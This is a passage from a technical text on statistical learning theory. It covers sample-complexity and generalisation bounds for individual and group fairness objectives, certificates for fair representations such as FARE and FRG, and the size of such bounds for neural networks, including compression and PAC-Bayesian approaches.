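Some classes do not need the extra slack. For linear predictors, the violating pairs are those on the far side of either of two hyperplanes in the space of $x-x'$ and $d(x,x')$. The indicators therefore have finite VC dimension, so we can get a bound by counting labellings, without a ramp. Unlike the ramp bound, this bound grows with the number of features.

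Rothblum and Yona also consider the average size of the violations, $\mathbb{E}\max(0,|h(x)-h(x')|-d(x,x'))$. This loss is already Lipschitz, so its bound has no extra slack. For the linear predictors and 10,000 people, the error is 0.046. The linear predictors whose average violation on the sample is within a given limit also form a convex set, which makes efficient training possible. The guarantee is harder to interpret, because an average violation of 0.01 still allows up to 10% of pairs to exceed the metric by more than 0.1.

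### Randomised classifiers

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, replace the metric with people's judgements. Stakeholders see pairs of individuals and may say that $x'$ deserves treatment at least as good as $x$. Let $w(x,x')$ be the share of stakeholders who say so. The learner returns a distribution $Q$ over yes-or-no classifiers, and its loss on a pair is

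$$w(x,x')\,\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[h(x)-h(x')]-\gamma\big).$$

A bound for the individual classifiers in $H$ does not extend to $Q$ by averaging, because this loss is not linear in $Q$. Suppose one classifier approves only $x$, another approves only $x'$, and the stakeholders judge that the two people should be treated equally. Each classifier violates this judgement, but a fair coin toss between them does not, because it gives both people the same chance of approval. Demographic parity avoids this difficulty because approval rates are linear in $Q$. A second difficulty is that the pairs shown to the stakeholders come from one sample and can overlap.

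Jung and colleagues approximate $Q$ by an even mixture of classifiers drawn from it. About $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ classifiers are enough to reproduce all approval probabilities on $2n$ points to within $\varepsilon$. Sauer's lemma bounds the number of such mixtures that differ on those points, and a ghost-sample argument completes the proof. The number of mixtures is still very large because each combines many classifiers, so for VC dimension $v$ the theorem needs on the order of $v\log^2n/\varepsilon^4$ people, compared with the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$. For linear classifiers with ten features and a threshold, the theorem needs about 7 billion people and 190 million judged pairs for an error of 0.1.

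Rademacher complexity avoids most of this increase in sample size if the pairs are disjoint. The approval probabilities of randomised classifiers are weighted averages of functions in $H$, so they have the same complexity as $H$. The loss is 1-Lipschitz in the difference between the two probabilities, so the contraction lemma bounds the error for $m$ pairs by $4R_m(H)+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. In the same example, 100,000 disjoint pairs (200,000 people) are enough for an error of 0.1.

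Jung and colleagues tested their method with 43 students, who each judged 50 pairs of defendants from COMPAS. They report fairness and accuracy only on the training data. Fifty pairs would give only a rough estimate of fairness on other pairs, since even for one classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality determines the average violation only to within 0.19.

In *Average Individual Fairness*, Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019) consider people who face many decisions, such as applicants to several schools. They draw people and classification tasks at random and define a person's error rate as their average error over tasks. The predictions are fair if this rate is within $\alpha$ of a common value for all but a share $\beta$ of people.

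This objective requires generalisation to both new people and new tasks. Sampling more people does not make the estimate of any one person's rate more accurate. For a rule fixed in advance that assigns a classifier to each task, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over 1,000 people guarantee estimates of all their rates to within 0.33 from 50 tasks and 0.073 from 1,000 tasks. Whether a person's rate is close to the common value is also a yes-or-no property of a randomised classifier, so averaging over the classifiers it mixes again fails.

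Training on a finite list of tasks also does not by itself provide a classifier for a new task. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues learns a weight for each person in the sample, and these weights determine a classifier for any new task. The proof of generalisation to new tasks depends on this construction. For classes of finite VC dimension, Kearns and colleagues show that polynomially many people and tasks are enough.

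### The objectives compared

| Objective | What carries over | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | The uniform bound for IPMs, at the same rate | The number of discriminators does not enter |
| Squared MMD over many tasks (Oneto and colleagues) | Symmetrisation, with each task as one observation | The error is of order $\sqrt{r/T}$, and more people per task do not lower the bound |
| Smoothed IPM for a continuous attribute (Kong and colleagues) | The supremum step and the covers of encoders and discriminators | Smoothing adds a bias, and the rate falls from $(D/n)^{1/2}$ to $(D/n)^{2/5}$ |
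| Distance covariance, fixed class | The finite-class bound, for bounded representations | $n/4$ replaces $n$ |
| Distance covariance, growing networks (Zhou and colleagues; Shi and colleagues) | A sampling error of order $\sqrt{M/n}$ | Approximation error slows the rate to $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$ or below, for the whole objective |
| Approximate metric-fairness (Rothblum and Yona) | The Rademacher bound on disjoint pairs | Infinite classes need an extra slack $1/G$, unless the violation indicators have finite VC dimension |
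| Average size of metric violations | The Rademacher bound on disjoint pairs | Half as many observations, with no extra slack |
| Perfect metric-fairness | Nothing | A sample can miss the pairs that violate it |
| Elicited judgements with randomised classifiers (Jung and colleagues) | The Rademacher bound, if the pairs are disjoint | A bound for single classifiers is not enough; the published proof needs order $1/\varepsilon^4$ people |
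| Average individual fairness (Kearns and colleagues) | Generalisation from polynomially many people and tasks | Both samples must be large, and new tasks need a rule that assigns classifiers |

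## Guarantees for every classifier built on a representation

A guarantee for all lenders requires two steps. First, the sample value $\hat D_V(h)$ must be close to the population value $D_V(h)$, which the bounds for composed classes ensure. Second, a small $D_V(h)$ must imply that the lenders' heads are fair, which is immediate only for heads in $V$. More data helps only with the first step.

Suppose an encoder outputs 0 for every older applicant and either $-1$ or 1, with equal probability, for each younger one. If $V$ contains only the function $v(z)=(1+z)/2$, then $v$ averages $1/2$ on both groups, so $D_V(h)=0$. But a lender who approves exactly the applicants with $z=0$ approves every older applicant and no younger one.

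### The worst head and the best adversary

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of the representation in the two groups. For any head $g$ with values in $[0,1]$,

$$\mathbb{E}[g(h(X))\mid S=0]-\mathbb{E}[g(h(X))\mid S=1]=\int g\,(p_0-p_1)\le\int\max(p_0-p_1,0).$$

The two sides are equal if $g$ is 1 where $p_0>p_1$ and 0 elsewhere. The opposite difference has the same maximum, because both densities integrate to 1. The largest parity gap over all heads is therefore the total variation distance between the groups' representations,

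$$\mathrm{TV}(h)=\frac12\int|p_0-p_1|.$$

If the representation takes only finitely many values, sums replace the integrals.

This distance also measures how well anyone can guess an applicant's group from the representation. Let an adversary $a$ answer 0 or 1. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates in the two groups:

$$\mathrm{BA}(a)=\frac12P(a=0\mid S=0)+\frac12P(a=1\mid S=1)=\frac12+\frac12\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid S=1]-\mathbb{E}[a\mid S=0]\big).$$

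The bracket is the signed parity gap of $a$, so the best adversary has balanced accuracy $\mathrm{BA}^*=\frac12+\frac12\mathrm{TV}(h)$. Equivalently, the worst parity gap is $2\,\mathrm{BA}^*-1$. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) bases its certificates on this identity, which comes from earlier work.

For example, suppose a representation has three values, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% among older applicants and 30%, 30% and 40% among younger ones. The best adversary predicts "older" for the first value, "younger" for the third, and either group for the second. Its balanced accuracy is 60%, so no lender's parity gap can exceed 0.20.

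### A head that memorises the sample

When all $n$ representations in the sample are distinct, the sample total variation is 1 even for a perfectly fair encoder. The head that attains this value stores the representations of the older applicants in the sample and approves only applicants whose representation is stored. With a continuous representation, it approves no new applicants, so its true gap is 0.

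A variant of a construction in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) shows that a cleverer analysis of the same data can't solve this in general. Suppose a trillion representations are equally common. In one population, a single coin toss for each representation decides the group of everyone who has it, so the representation determines the group and the worst gap is 1. In another population, a separate coin toss decides each person's group, and the worst gap is 0. A sample of 10,000 people contains a repeated representation with probability 0.00005. Samples without a repeat have the same distribution in both populations. A certificate that is valid with 95% confidence must be 1 for at least 95% of samples from the first population, so it is also 1 for almost 95% of samples from the second.

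However, this error inflates the sample distance. The earlier one-sided bound for a finished encoder holds for any discriminator class, so with 9,500 older and 500 younger applicants and $\delta=0.05$, the true distance exceeds the sample value by at most 0.056. To get a useful certificate, we need to reduce the inflation.

### Finitely many representation values

Jovanović and colleagues allow the encoder only $k$ different outputs, which they call cells. A yes-or-no head then amounts to a choice of cells to approve, so there are only $2^k$ of them. Heads with values between 0 and 1 are weighted averages of these and cannot have larger gaps. For a finished encoder, the finite-class bound gives

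$$|\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}(h)-\mathrm{TV}(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\log2+\log(1/\delta)}{2}\Big(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\Big)}.$$

With the same 10,000 applicants, this is 0.091 for six cells and 0.20 for fifty.

FARE, the method of Jovanović and colleagues, computes its certificate differently, by bounding the adversary's success in each cell. Let $p(i)$ be the share of the population in cell $i$, $q_i(s)$ the share of group $s$ within that cell, and $\pi_s$ the group's share of the whole population. By Bayes' rule,

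$$\mathrm{BA}^*=\sum_{i=1}^kp(i)\,\max\Big(\frac{q_i(0)}{2\pi_0},\ \frac{q_i(1)}{2\pi_1}\Big).$$

The total failure probability is 0.05, and each of the three unknown quantities gets part of it.

- The training data give a confidence interval for the group shares $\pi_s$, with failure probability 0.005. FARE can reuse these data because the group shares do not depend on the encoder.
- Validation data that played no part in training give an interval for $q_i$ in every cell. The total failure probability is 0.04, and the union bound divides it equally among the cells. Together with the limits on $\pi_s$, these intervals give an upper limit $t_i$ on the maximum in the formula.
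- The test data give the average of $t_i$ over people. Hoeffding's inequality adds $(\max_it_i-\min_it_i)\sqrt{\log(1/0.005)/(2n)}$, with failure probability 0.005. If the result is $B$, the certificate is $2B-1$.

The first two steps use exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. The third step needs separate data because Hoeffding's inequality requires the limits $t_i$ to be fixed in advance.

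Small cells make the certificate loose. Suppose the groups are equally large and there are ten cells. If a cell contains 1,000 people from the validation data and 550 of them are younger, the upper limit on the younger share is about 0.595, so the cell counts as 0.19 in the parity gap instead of 0.10. If the cell contains 100 people and 55 of them are younger, it counts as 0.38.

Part of this looseness arises because the procedure assumes the worst case in every cell at once. If ten cells of 1,000 people were all exactly balanced, the certificate would still be about 0.09. The one-sided bound above would give 0.024 on the same 10,000 people, because it allows only for the error in the total.

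The encoder itself is a decision tree, which divides people by a series of questions about their features. Everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same representation. When the tree chooses a question, it minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,G_y+\gamma\,(0.5-G_s),\qquad G=2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of positive labels for $G_y$ and the share of one group for $G_s$. The first term favours leaves with similar outcomes, and the second favours leaves that mix the groups. Jovanović and colleagues report the following results for three settings, which also differ in the smallest permitted leaf (1,000, 100 and 10 people).

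| Weight $\gamma$ on fairness | Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Parity gap of a trained classifier | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

More cells preserve more information but raise the certificate. Statistical error explains only part of the difference between the last two columns, because the classifier was not trained to be unfair. On Health, a dataset of insurance records with age as the sensitive attribute, one encoder gave 79.3% accuracy, a parity gap of 0.262 and a certificate of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and every parity gap stayed below the certificate.

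Classifiers built on FARE's most accurate encoders were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the raw data. The loss in accuracy was larger on prediction tasks that the encoder was not trained for. On one of five such tasks, with the measured gap limited to 0.20, FARE reached 67.4% accuracy with a certificate of 0.48, while a competing method without a certificate reached 73.0%.

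### Adding noise to the representation

Gitiaux and Rangwala keep a continuous representation but add random noise to it before release. Two people with different records can then receive the same representation, so a sample also provides information about people who are not in it. They measure this overlap by the chi-squared mutual information between the record $X$ and the released representation $Z$:

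$$I_{\chi^2}(X,Z)=\mathbb{E}_X\int\frac{p(z\mid X)^2}{p(z)}\,dz-1.$$

For a deterministic encoder with $K$ possible outputs, each with positive probability, this equals $K-1$, because the inner term is $1/P(Z=h(X))$, whose mean is $K$. Using a finite number of outputs is therefore one way to keep the information finite.

To see why a finite value is sufficient, let the bureau estimate the density $p_s$ of each group by $\hat p_s(z)$, the average of $p(z\mid x_i)$ over the group's $n_s$ sampled members. This is possible because the bureau knows its own encoder and noise. Let $I_s$ be the chi-squared information within group $s$. Since $\hat p_s$ is an average of independent terms with mean $p_s$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

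$$\mathbb{E}\int|\hat p_s-p_s|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\int\frac{(\hat p_s-p_s)^2}{p_s}}=\sqrt{\frac{I_s}{n_s}}.$$

The expected error in the total variation distance is therefore at most $\frac12\big(\sqrt{I_0/n_0}+\sqrt{I_1/n_1}\big)$. For fifty cells and groups of 9,500 and 500, the bound is 0.19.

In the other direction, Gitiaux and Rangwala consider auditors, which are methods that learn to guess the group from a sample of $n$ people. They show that for every encoder without noise that has $K$ outputs, and every auditor, there is a population in which the worst gap is 1 but the auditor's gap on new people averages at most $1-(1-1/K)^n$. With a million outputs and 10,000 people, this bound is about 0.01. The proof again assigns each output to a group by a single coin toss, so the auditor can only guess the group for outputs that are not in the sample. If the encoder gives every record a different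 output and the number of records is unlimited, the auditor's gap can be arbitrarily close to 0. They conjecture that a similar limit holds for encoders with noise.

This necessary condition concerns the worst population, so infinite chi-squared information on one population does not mean that auditing fails there. In their example, they divide $[0,1]$ into the intervals from $1/(i+1)$ to $1/i$, give each interval its own output and assign each to a group by a coin toss. The chi-squared information is infinite for uniformly distributed records, and they state that every auditor has an average gap of 0. But the intervals missing from a sample of 10,000 contain only about 0.9% of the population on average, so an auditor that memorises the groups of the intervals in the sample is nearly always right.

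Gaussian noise keeps the information finite for every population, provided the encoder's outputs are bounded. If the outputs have length at most $r$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, comparing Gaussians directly gives

$$I_{\chi^2}(X,Z)\le e^{4r^2/\sigma^2}-1.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of outputs but is very sensitive to the amount of noise. For groups of 9,500 and 500, the expected error is at most 0.036 for $\sigma=2r$ and 0.20 for $\sigma=r$. For $\sigma=r/2$, the bound is vacuous.

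Jovanović and colleagues object that Gitiaux and Rangwala bound only the expected error, and that the largest output of a neural network is hard to compute. Both problems are easy to solve once the encoder is finished. The bureau can limit the largest output by shortening any output longer than $r$ to length $r$. Replacing one person in group $s$ changes $\hat p_s$ by at most $1/n_s$ in total variation, so the one-sided bound above applies to the distance between the estimated densities, with the same allowance of 0.056.

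Gitiaux and Rangwala compared their method with two methods that train one network to detect unfairness and an encoder to prevent that detection. On Swiss Roll, a synthetic dataset, the detecting networks measured gaps of only 0.05 and 0.04, but classifiers trained afterwards reached 0.79 and 0.80. With noise, the measured gap was 0.08 and the later classifier reached 0.13. On synthetic images of simple shapes, also with noise, the measured gap was 0.14 and the later classifier reached 0.20. Noise removed most of the underestimate, but later classifiers could still exceed the measured gap.

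The loss of accuracy varied by dataset. On Swiss Roll, the error in reconstructing the original records rose from at most 0.09 to 1.19, while on the images it stayed at 0.01. On Adult, income predictions made with the noisy encoder were less accurate than those made with the other methods at small parity gaps and more accurate at large ones.

### Restricting the heads

A third approach is to promise fairness only for certain heads. A head $g$ does not have to be in $V$ if functions in $V$ can approximate it. Suppose that for some constants $b$ and $c_1,\dots,c_J$ and some $v_1,\dots,v_J\in V$, every representation $z$ satisfies

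$$\Big|g(z)-b-\sum_{j=1}^Jc_jv_j(z)\Big|\le\kappa.$$

Then

$$\Delta(g\circ h)\le C\,D_V(h)+2\kappa,\qquad C=\sum_{j=1}^J|c_j|.$$

Replacing $g$ with its approximation changes each group's average by at most $\kappa$, which adds at most $2\kappa$ to the gap. The constant $b$ cancels, and each $v_j$ contributes at most $|c_j|D_V(h)$. If a single function in $V$ lies within $\kappa$ of $g$, the bound is $D_V(h)+2\kappa$. In the opening example, the best approximation to the head that approves only $z=0$ is the constant $1/2$, so $\kappa=1/2$ and the bound is unavoidably vacuous.

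A guarantee for smooth heads may cover scores but not the decisions based on them. If a head gives every older applicant a score of 0.51 and every younger applicant 0.49, the gap in scores is 0.02. If everyone with a score of at least 0.50 is approved, the gap in approval rates is 1. Continuous functions approximate the jump at the cutoff poorly if some representations lie close to it.

The discriminator class can still be much smaller than the class of heads it controls. Kim and colleagues prove that if $D_V(h)=0$ for their sigmoid discriminators, the two groups' representations have the same distribution, so every head is fair. This is because the groups then have equal shares on each side of every hyperplane, and these shares determine a distribution.

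For values above 0, Park and colleagues prove a quantitative result for the discriminators $\max(0,\theta\cdot z+b)$ on representations of length at most 1. Let the encoder have $m$ outputs, and let $g$ be a head with smoothness $\beta$, meaning roughly $\beta$ bounded derivatives, and norm at most 1. For some constant $c$ that depends on $m$ and $\beta$,

$$\Delta(g\circ h)\le\begin{cases}c\,D_V(h)&\text{if }\beta>(m+3)/2,\\ c\,D_V(h)^{2\beta/(m+3)}&\text{if }\beta<(m+3)/2.\end{cases}$$

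This has the same form as the approximation bound. If very smooth heads are combinations of these discriminators with bounded total weight $C$, then $\kappa=0$. For a rougher head, a closer approximation needs larger weights, so reducing $\kappa$ increases $C$.

With ten outputs and $\beta=1$, the exponent is $2/13$. Leaving aside the constant $c$, $D_V(h)=0.01$ guarantees only that the parity gap is at most 0.49. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, $D_V(h)$ must be about 0.0000003. Confirming such a small value would take a sample of around ten trillion people, because the sampling error of $D_V(h)$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

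The second step therefore reintroduces the slow rate of the Wasserstein distance. In this case, estimating that distance directly gives an error of order $n^{-1/10}$, while going through the small discriminator class gives $n^{-1/13}$. The small class is clearly better for very smooth heads, where the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, but with ten outputs this requires $\beta>6.5$. The constant $c$ is also unspecified, so the theorem gives no numerical certificate.

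Restricting the heads can preserve more accuracy than restricting the encoder. In a comparison by Jovanović and colleagues, the sigmoid method of Kim and colleagues reached 78.3% accuracy on one of the new tasks with the measured gap limited to 0.20, compared with 74.4% for FARE. But none of the sigmoid method's encoders brought the gap down to 0.15, whereas FARE brought it below 0.05 with 69.5% accuracy and a certificate of 0.12.

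### Testing a threshold chosen in advance

FARE calculates a certificate for whatever encoder it has trained. In FRG, Luo and colleagues' method, the user first chooses the largest acceptable gap $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, and the method returns either an encoder that passes a test or the message "No Solution Found". FRG uses one part of the data to train the encoder and the adversary and the rest for the test, with a 90%/10% split in the experiments.

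FRG trains the encoder with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a record into a random vector and the other reconstructs the record from it. FRG minimises the reconstruction error while trying to keep a predicted result of the fairness test within the limit. Along with the encoder, it updates an adversary that predicts the group from the representation. Because training checks the same data many times, the predicted test result is likely to be too optimistic, so FRG multiplies it by a safety factor, usually 2.

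The test uses an adversary trained on the first part of the data. On the second part, FRG forms random pairs of one person from each group and subtracts the adversary's output for one from its output for the other. Student's t-test turns these differences into a confidence interval for the adversary's signed parity gap. The encoder passes if the whole interval lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. FRG makes no second attempt after a failure, because repeated tests would increase the chance that an unfair encoder passes by luck.

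The proof assumes the best possible adversary, which training only approximates. A weaker adversary makes the encoder look fairer than it is, whereas the total variation computed from a sample tends to make it look less fair. In the population where coin tosses assign each of a trillion representations to a group, a trained adversary has a gap near 0 on new people, so the encoder would usually pass even though its worst gap is 1.

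The adversary's training objective also matters. Luo and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no answers the parity gap equals $|\mathrm{Cov}(a,S)|/\mathrm{Var}(S)$, so the best adversary maximises this covariance rather than accuracy. Suppose 5% of applicants are younger, and a yes-or-no representation is "yes" for 20% of younger and 5% of older applicants. Most applicants are older whether the representation is "yes" or "no", so the most accurate adversary always answers "older" and has a gap of 0. An adversary that answers "younger" whenever the representation is "yes" has a gap of 0.15, the largest possible.

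The t-test needs enough data for the average difference to be approximately normal. If the adversary gives everyone in the test data the same answer, all differences are 0 and the interval has length 0, whatever the sample size. Luo and colleagues also tried Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this problem, but found its intervals too wide for their data.

FRG was tested on Adult, Health and a set of California census records with $\delta=0.1$, using 20 random training sets for each setting. It exceeded the chosen limit in at most 10% of the runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. The six other methods either exceeded the limit more often or predicted less accurately. FARE stayed within the limit, but its certificates were often several times larger than $\varepsilon$.

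Twenty runs are a small sample for checking a failure rate of 10%. Even if none fails, a 95% confidence interval includes failure rates up to 14%. The evaluation also measured unfairness with trained classifiers, so it could not detect unfairness that such classifiers miss.

Strict limits can remove most of the useful information. On Adult with $\varepsilon=0.035$ and $\delta=0.01$, Luo and colleagues measured prediction quality by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.50 for guessing. With the usual safety factor of 2, FRG always returned an encoder, but the AUC was only 0.59. The AUC fell to 0.50 with factors of 2.25 and above, and FRG never found a solution with factors of 1.5 and below.

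*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) gives an earlier version that does not need an adversary. It tests an upper bound on the Shannon mutual information $I$ between the representation and the group, because this information limits the parity gap of every classifier built on the representation. For two equal groups, Pinsker's inequality limits the gap to $\sqrt{2I}$, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires $I \le 0.005$. In their later paper, Luo and colleagues found this approach too loose to be practical, because encoders that met the condition were of little use for prediction.

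### When the population changes

All these certificates apply only to the population that the test data came from, and to heads that use only the representation. They don't cover a lender that has different applicants or combines the representation with its own data.

The guarantee still holds if lenders predict a different outcome, because the parity gap does not involve the outcome. But if the distribution of applicants' records in group $s$ changes by at most $\eta_s$ in total variation, the worst gap can grow by up to $\eta_0+\eta_1$, by the triangle inequality. With a certificate of 0.10 and changes of 0.08 and 0.12, the limit for the lender's applicants is 0.30.

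When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on California census data from 2015 and evaluated it on data from 2016, the results became somewhat worse. Luo and colleagues leave guarantees under changes in records or group membership to future work. If a lender can supply a random sample of its own applicants, labelled by group, the bureau can test the finished encoder again. With 9,500 older and 500 younger applicants, the allowance is again 0.056 for one lender at $\delta=0.05$. For twenty lenders at once, the union bound raises it to 0.079.

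## How large the bounds are for neural networks

Most examples so far used linear encoders, short lists of candidates or small decision trees. In practice, encoders are often neural networks with thousands to billions of weights. The bounds still hold for these networks, but a bound on an error rate or a parity gap is useful only if it is well below 1.

### Counting stored weights

A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each belongs to a finite class with $\log|H|=16\times10^9\times\log2\approx1.1\times10^{10}$. The finite-class bound is therefore vacuous with fewer than about 5.5 billion independent examples, and a bound of 0.1 requires a hundred times as many. Language models train on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), but tokens from the same document are not independent. If 15 trillion tokens come from independent documents of 1,000 tokens each, then $n$ is the number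 of documents, 15 billion, and the bound is 0.61.

The credit bureau has much less data. With a million records, the finite-class bound on the error rate stays below 0.1 for networks with up to about 1,800 such weights. If 5% of the records belong to younger applicants, the direct bound on the parity gap stays below 0.1 only for networks with up to 85 weights.

### Norms instead of counts

Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Suppose a network multiplies its input by matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$ in turn and applies a 1-Lipschitz activation, with value 0 at 0, between them. The last layer is linear in its inputs, so its complexity is at most its norm times the mean length of a signed sum of those inputs. A version of the contraction lemma then removes the activation, which leaves a similar sum for a network with one layer fewer. Repeating this step, which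 is called peeling, gives a bound that contains the product of all the layers' norms.

Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir proved the best-known result of this kind, which Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) review in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*. For inputs of length at most $R$, the Rademacher complexity is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2L\prod_{\ell}\|A_\ell\|_F^2}{n}},$$

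where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. The width of the network does not appear, which is why *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* can use such bounds for arbitrarily wide networks. But the product grows exponentially with depth. If every matrix has rank 10 and neither stretches nor shrinks vectors in those ten directions, each factor is 10. For $R=1$ and ten layers, bringing the expression down to 1 takes $10^{11}$ examples.

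Covering arguments give smaller products of norms. The spectral norm $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. Changing one matrix by $E$ changes the output by at most $\|E\|R$ times the product of the other matrices' spectral norms, so covers of the individual layers combine into a cover of the network. In the example above, every spectral norm is 1, so their product is also 1 and does not enlarge the bound.

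In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) calculated the complexity term of the 2017 spectral-norm bound for networks with nine hidden layers, trained on MNIST. It ranged from $2\times10^{15}$ to $1.5\times10^{16}$. Taking the square root of the smallest value and dividing by $\sqrt{60{,}000}$, for the 60,000 training images, gives about 187,000, while the measured difference between test and training error was about 0.02.

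Ledent and colleagues reduce the complexity by using the fact that trained weight matrices are often close to low rank. A matrix with $W$ rows, $W$ columns and rank $r$ has only about $2Wr$ free parameters instead of $W^2$. For approximately low-rank matrices, they split each matrix at a threshold $\tau$ on its singular values $s_i$, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. If $\sum_is_i^p\le M^p$ for some $p$ between 0 and 2, at most $M^p/\tau^p$ singular values exceed $\tau$. That part has few parameters, so they count them. The rest has small entries, so they cover it using its norm. With the best $\tau$, the logarithm of the covering number at scale $\varepsilon$ for matrices with $m$ rows and $d$ columns is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

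$$(m+d)\Big(\frac{MR}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{2p/(p+2)}.$$

As $p$ goes to 0, the second factor becomes the rank. For a network of width $W$, depth $L$ and rank $r$, the required sample size is then of order $WrL^2$ instead of $W^2L^2$. With $W=1{,}000$, $L=10$ and $r=10$, this reduces the sample size from 100 million to a million, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is still more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

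### Networks that fit random labels

A 2017 experiment showed that better constants would not be enough. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes) with a random one, then trained standard image networks on the result. The networks still reached a training error of 0, although nobody can predict random labels on new images. Trained on the true labels, one of these networks classified about 86% of new images correctly.

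A class that can fit random labels perfectly has nearly the largest possible Rademacher complexity, so every bound based on the complexity of that whole class is vacuous. A network trained on the true labels generalises and one trained on random labels does not, even though both have the same architecture and training method. A useful bound must therefore depend on something that differs between them, such as the learned weights. Weight norms meet this first requirement, because networks that fit random labels tend to have larger weights.

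### When every uniform bound fails

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that uniform convergence can fail even on the small set of functions that a training method returns, although all of them have low risk.

A simplified version of their example uses a linear classifier and 10,000 training examples. The label $y$ is $\pm1$ with equal probability. The first feature is $0.01y$, and the other two million are noise, each $\pm0.001$ at random. Training computes the weight vector $w=\sum_iy_ix_i$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$.

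On a new example, the first feature contributes $10{,}000\times0.01^2=1$ to $y\,w\cdot x$. The noise adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.14, so by Hoeffding's inequality an error has probability at most $e^{-25}$. If we reverse the signs of all the noise features in a training example, the reversed noise contributes $-2$, because $w$ contains the original noise, which has squared length 2. The total is then about $-1$, so with near certainty the classifier misclassifies all 10,000 reversed examples.

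The reversed examples form a sample with the same distribution as the original one. Let $H_0$ be any set of classifiers, fixed in advance, that contains the trained classifier for 95% of samples, and suppose that a uniform bound $\varepsilon$ holds on $H_0$ for 95% of samples. Then with probability of about 90% or more, the trained classifier is in $H_0$ and the bound also holds on the reversed sample. The classifier's empirical risk on the reversed sample is 1 and its risk is almost 0, so $\varepsilon$ must be almost 1.

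Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same behaviour in a neural network that separates two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The argument rules out bounds on $|\hat L(h)-L(h)|$ but not one-sided bounds on $L(h)-\hat L(h)$, because the classifier's empirical risk on the reversed sample is higher than its true risk. In the example, a one-sided bound holds trivially if we already know that every classifier in $H_0$ has low risk, which is what we wanted to prove.

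### Charging each function for its description

The finite-class bound gives every function the same share of the failure probability $\delta$. We can instead give a function $h$ the share $\delta\pi(h)$, where the weights $\pi(h)$ are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. The union bound then works for a countably infinite class too, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ satisfies

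$$|\hat L(h)-L(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\pi(h))+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If a code describes $h$ in $b(h)$ bits and no codeword is the beginning of another, we can set $\pi(h)=2^{-b(h)}$, which gives $\log(1/\pi(h))=b(h)\log2$. A network that compresses well therefore has a small bound, however many weights it has. For example, if a billion 16-bit weights compress to one megabyte, the bound with 100 million independent documents is 0.17, compared with 7.4 without compression.

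The bound applies to the decoded network, which may predict slightly worse than the original. This helps in the example with two million noise features. The trained classifier there cannot have a short description, because its two-sided bound has to be nearly 1, but a classifier that keeps only the first feature takes a few bits to describe and is always right.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used compression to obtain non-vacuous generalisation bounds for large language models. They trained only a low-dimensional change to the random initial weights and stored it in few bits. Their observations were documents. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) later used tokens instead, which gives a much larger $n$. The bound then concerns next-token predictions in the contexts that occur in the training data, so it is less informative about entirely new documents.

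### Bounds that depend on the trained network

PAC-Bayesian bounds extend these weights to uncountable classes. The analyst fixes a prior, a probability distribution $\pi$ over functions, before seeing the data. Training returns another distribution $\rho$, called the posterior, and a randomised classifier draws a new function from $\rho$ for each prediction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\rho$ at once, its risk and empirical risk differ by at most

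$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$ measures how far training moved the distribution. If $\rho$ puts all its mass on one function $h$ in a countable class, the divergence is $\log(1/\pi(h))$, as in the previous bound. Under a continuous prior it is infinite for a single function, so the posterior has to be spread out.

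Li and Xu obtain a bound for single functions by using the prior mass of a ball around $h$. Let $B(h,\varepsilon)$ contain all functions whose generalisation gap differs from that of $h$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Up to a constant factor and a small confidence term, they show

$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\le\inf_\varepsilon\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(1/\pi(B(h,\varepsilon))\big)}{n}}\right\}.$$

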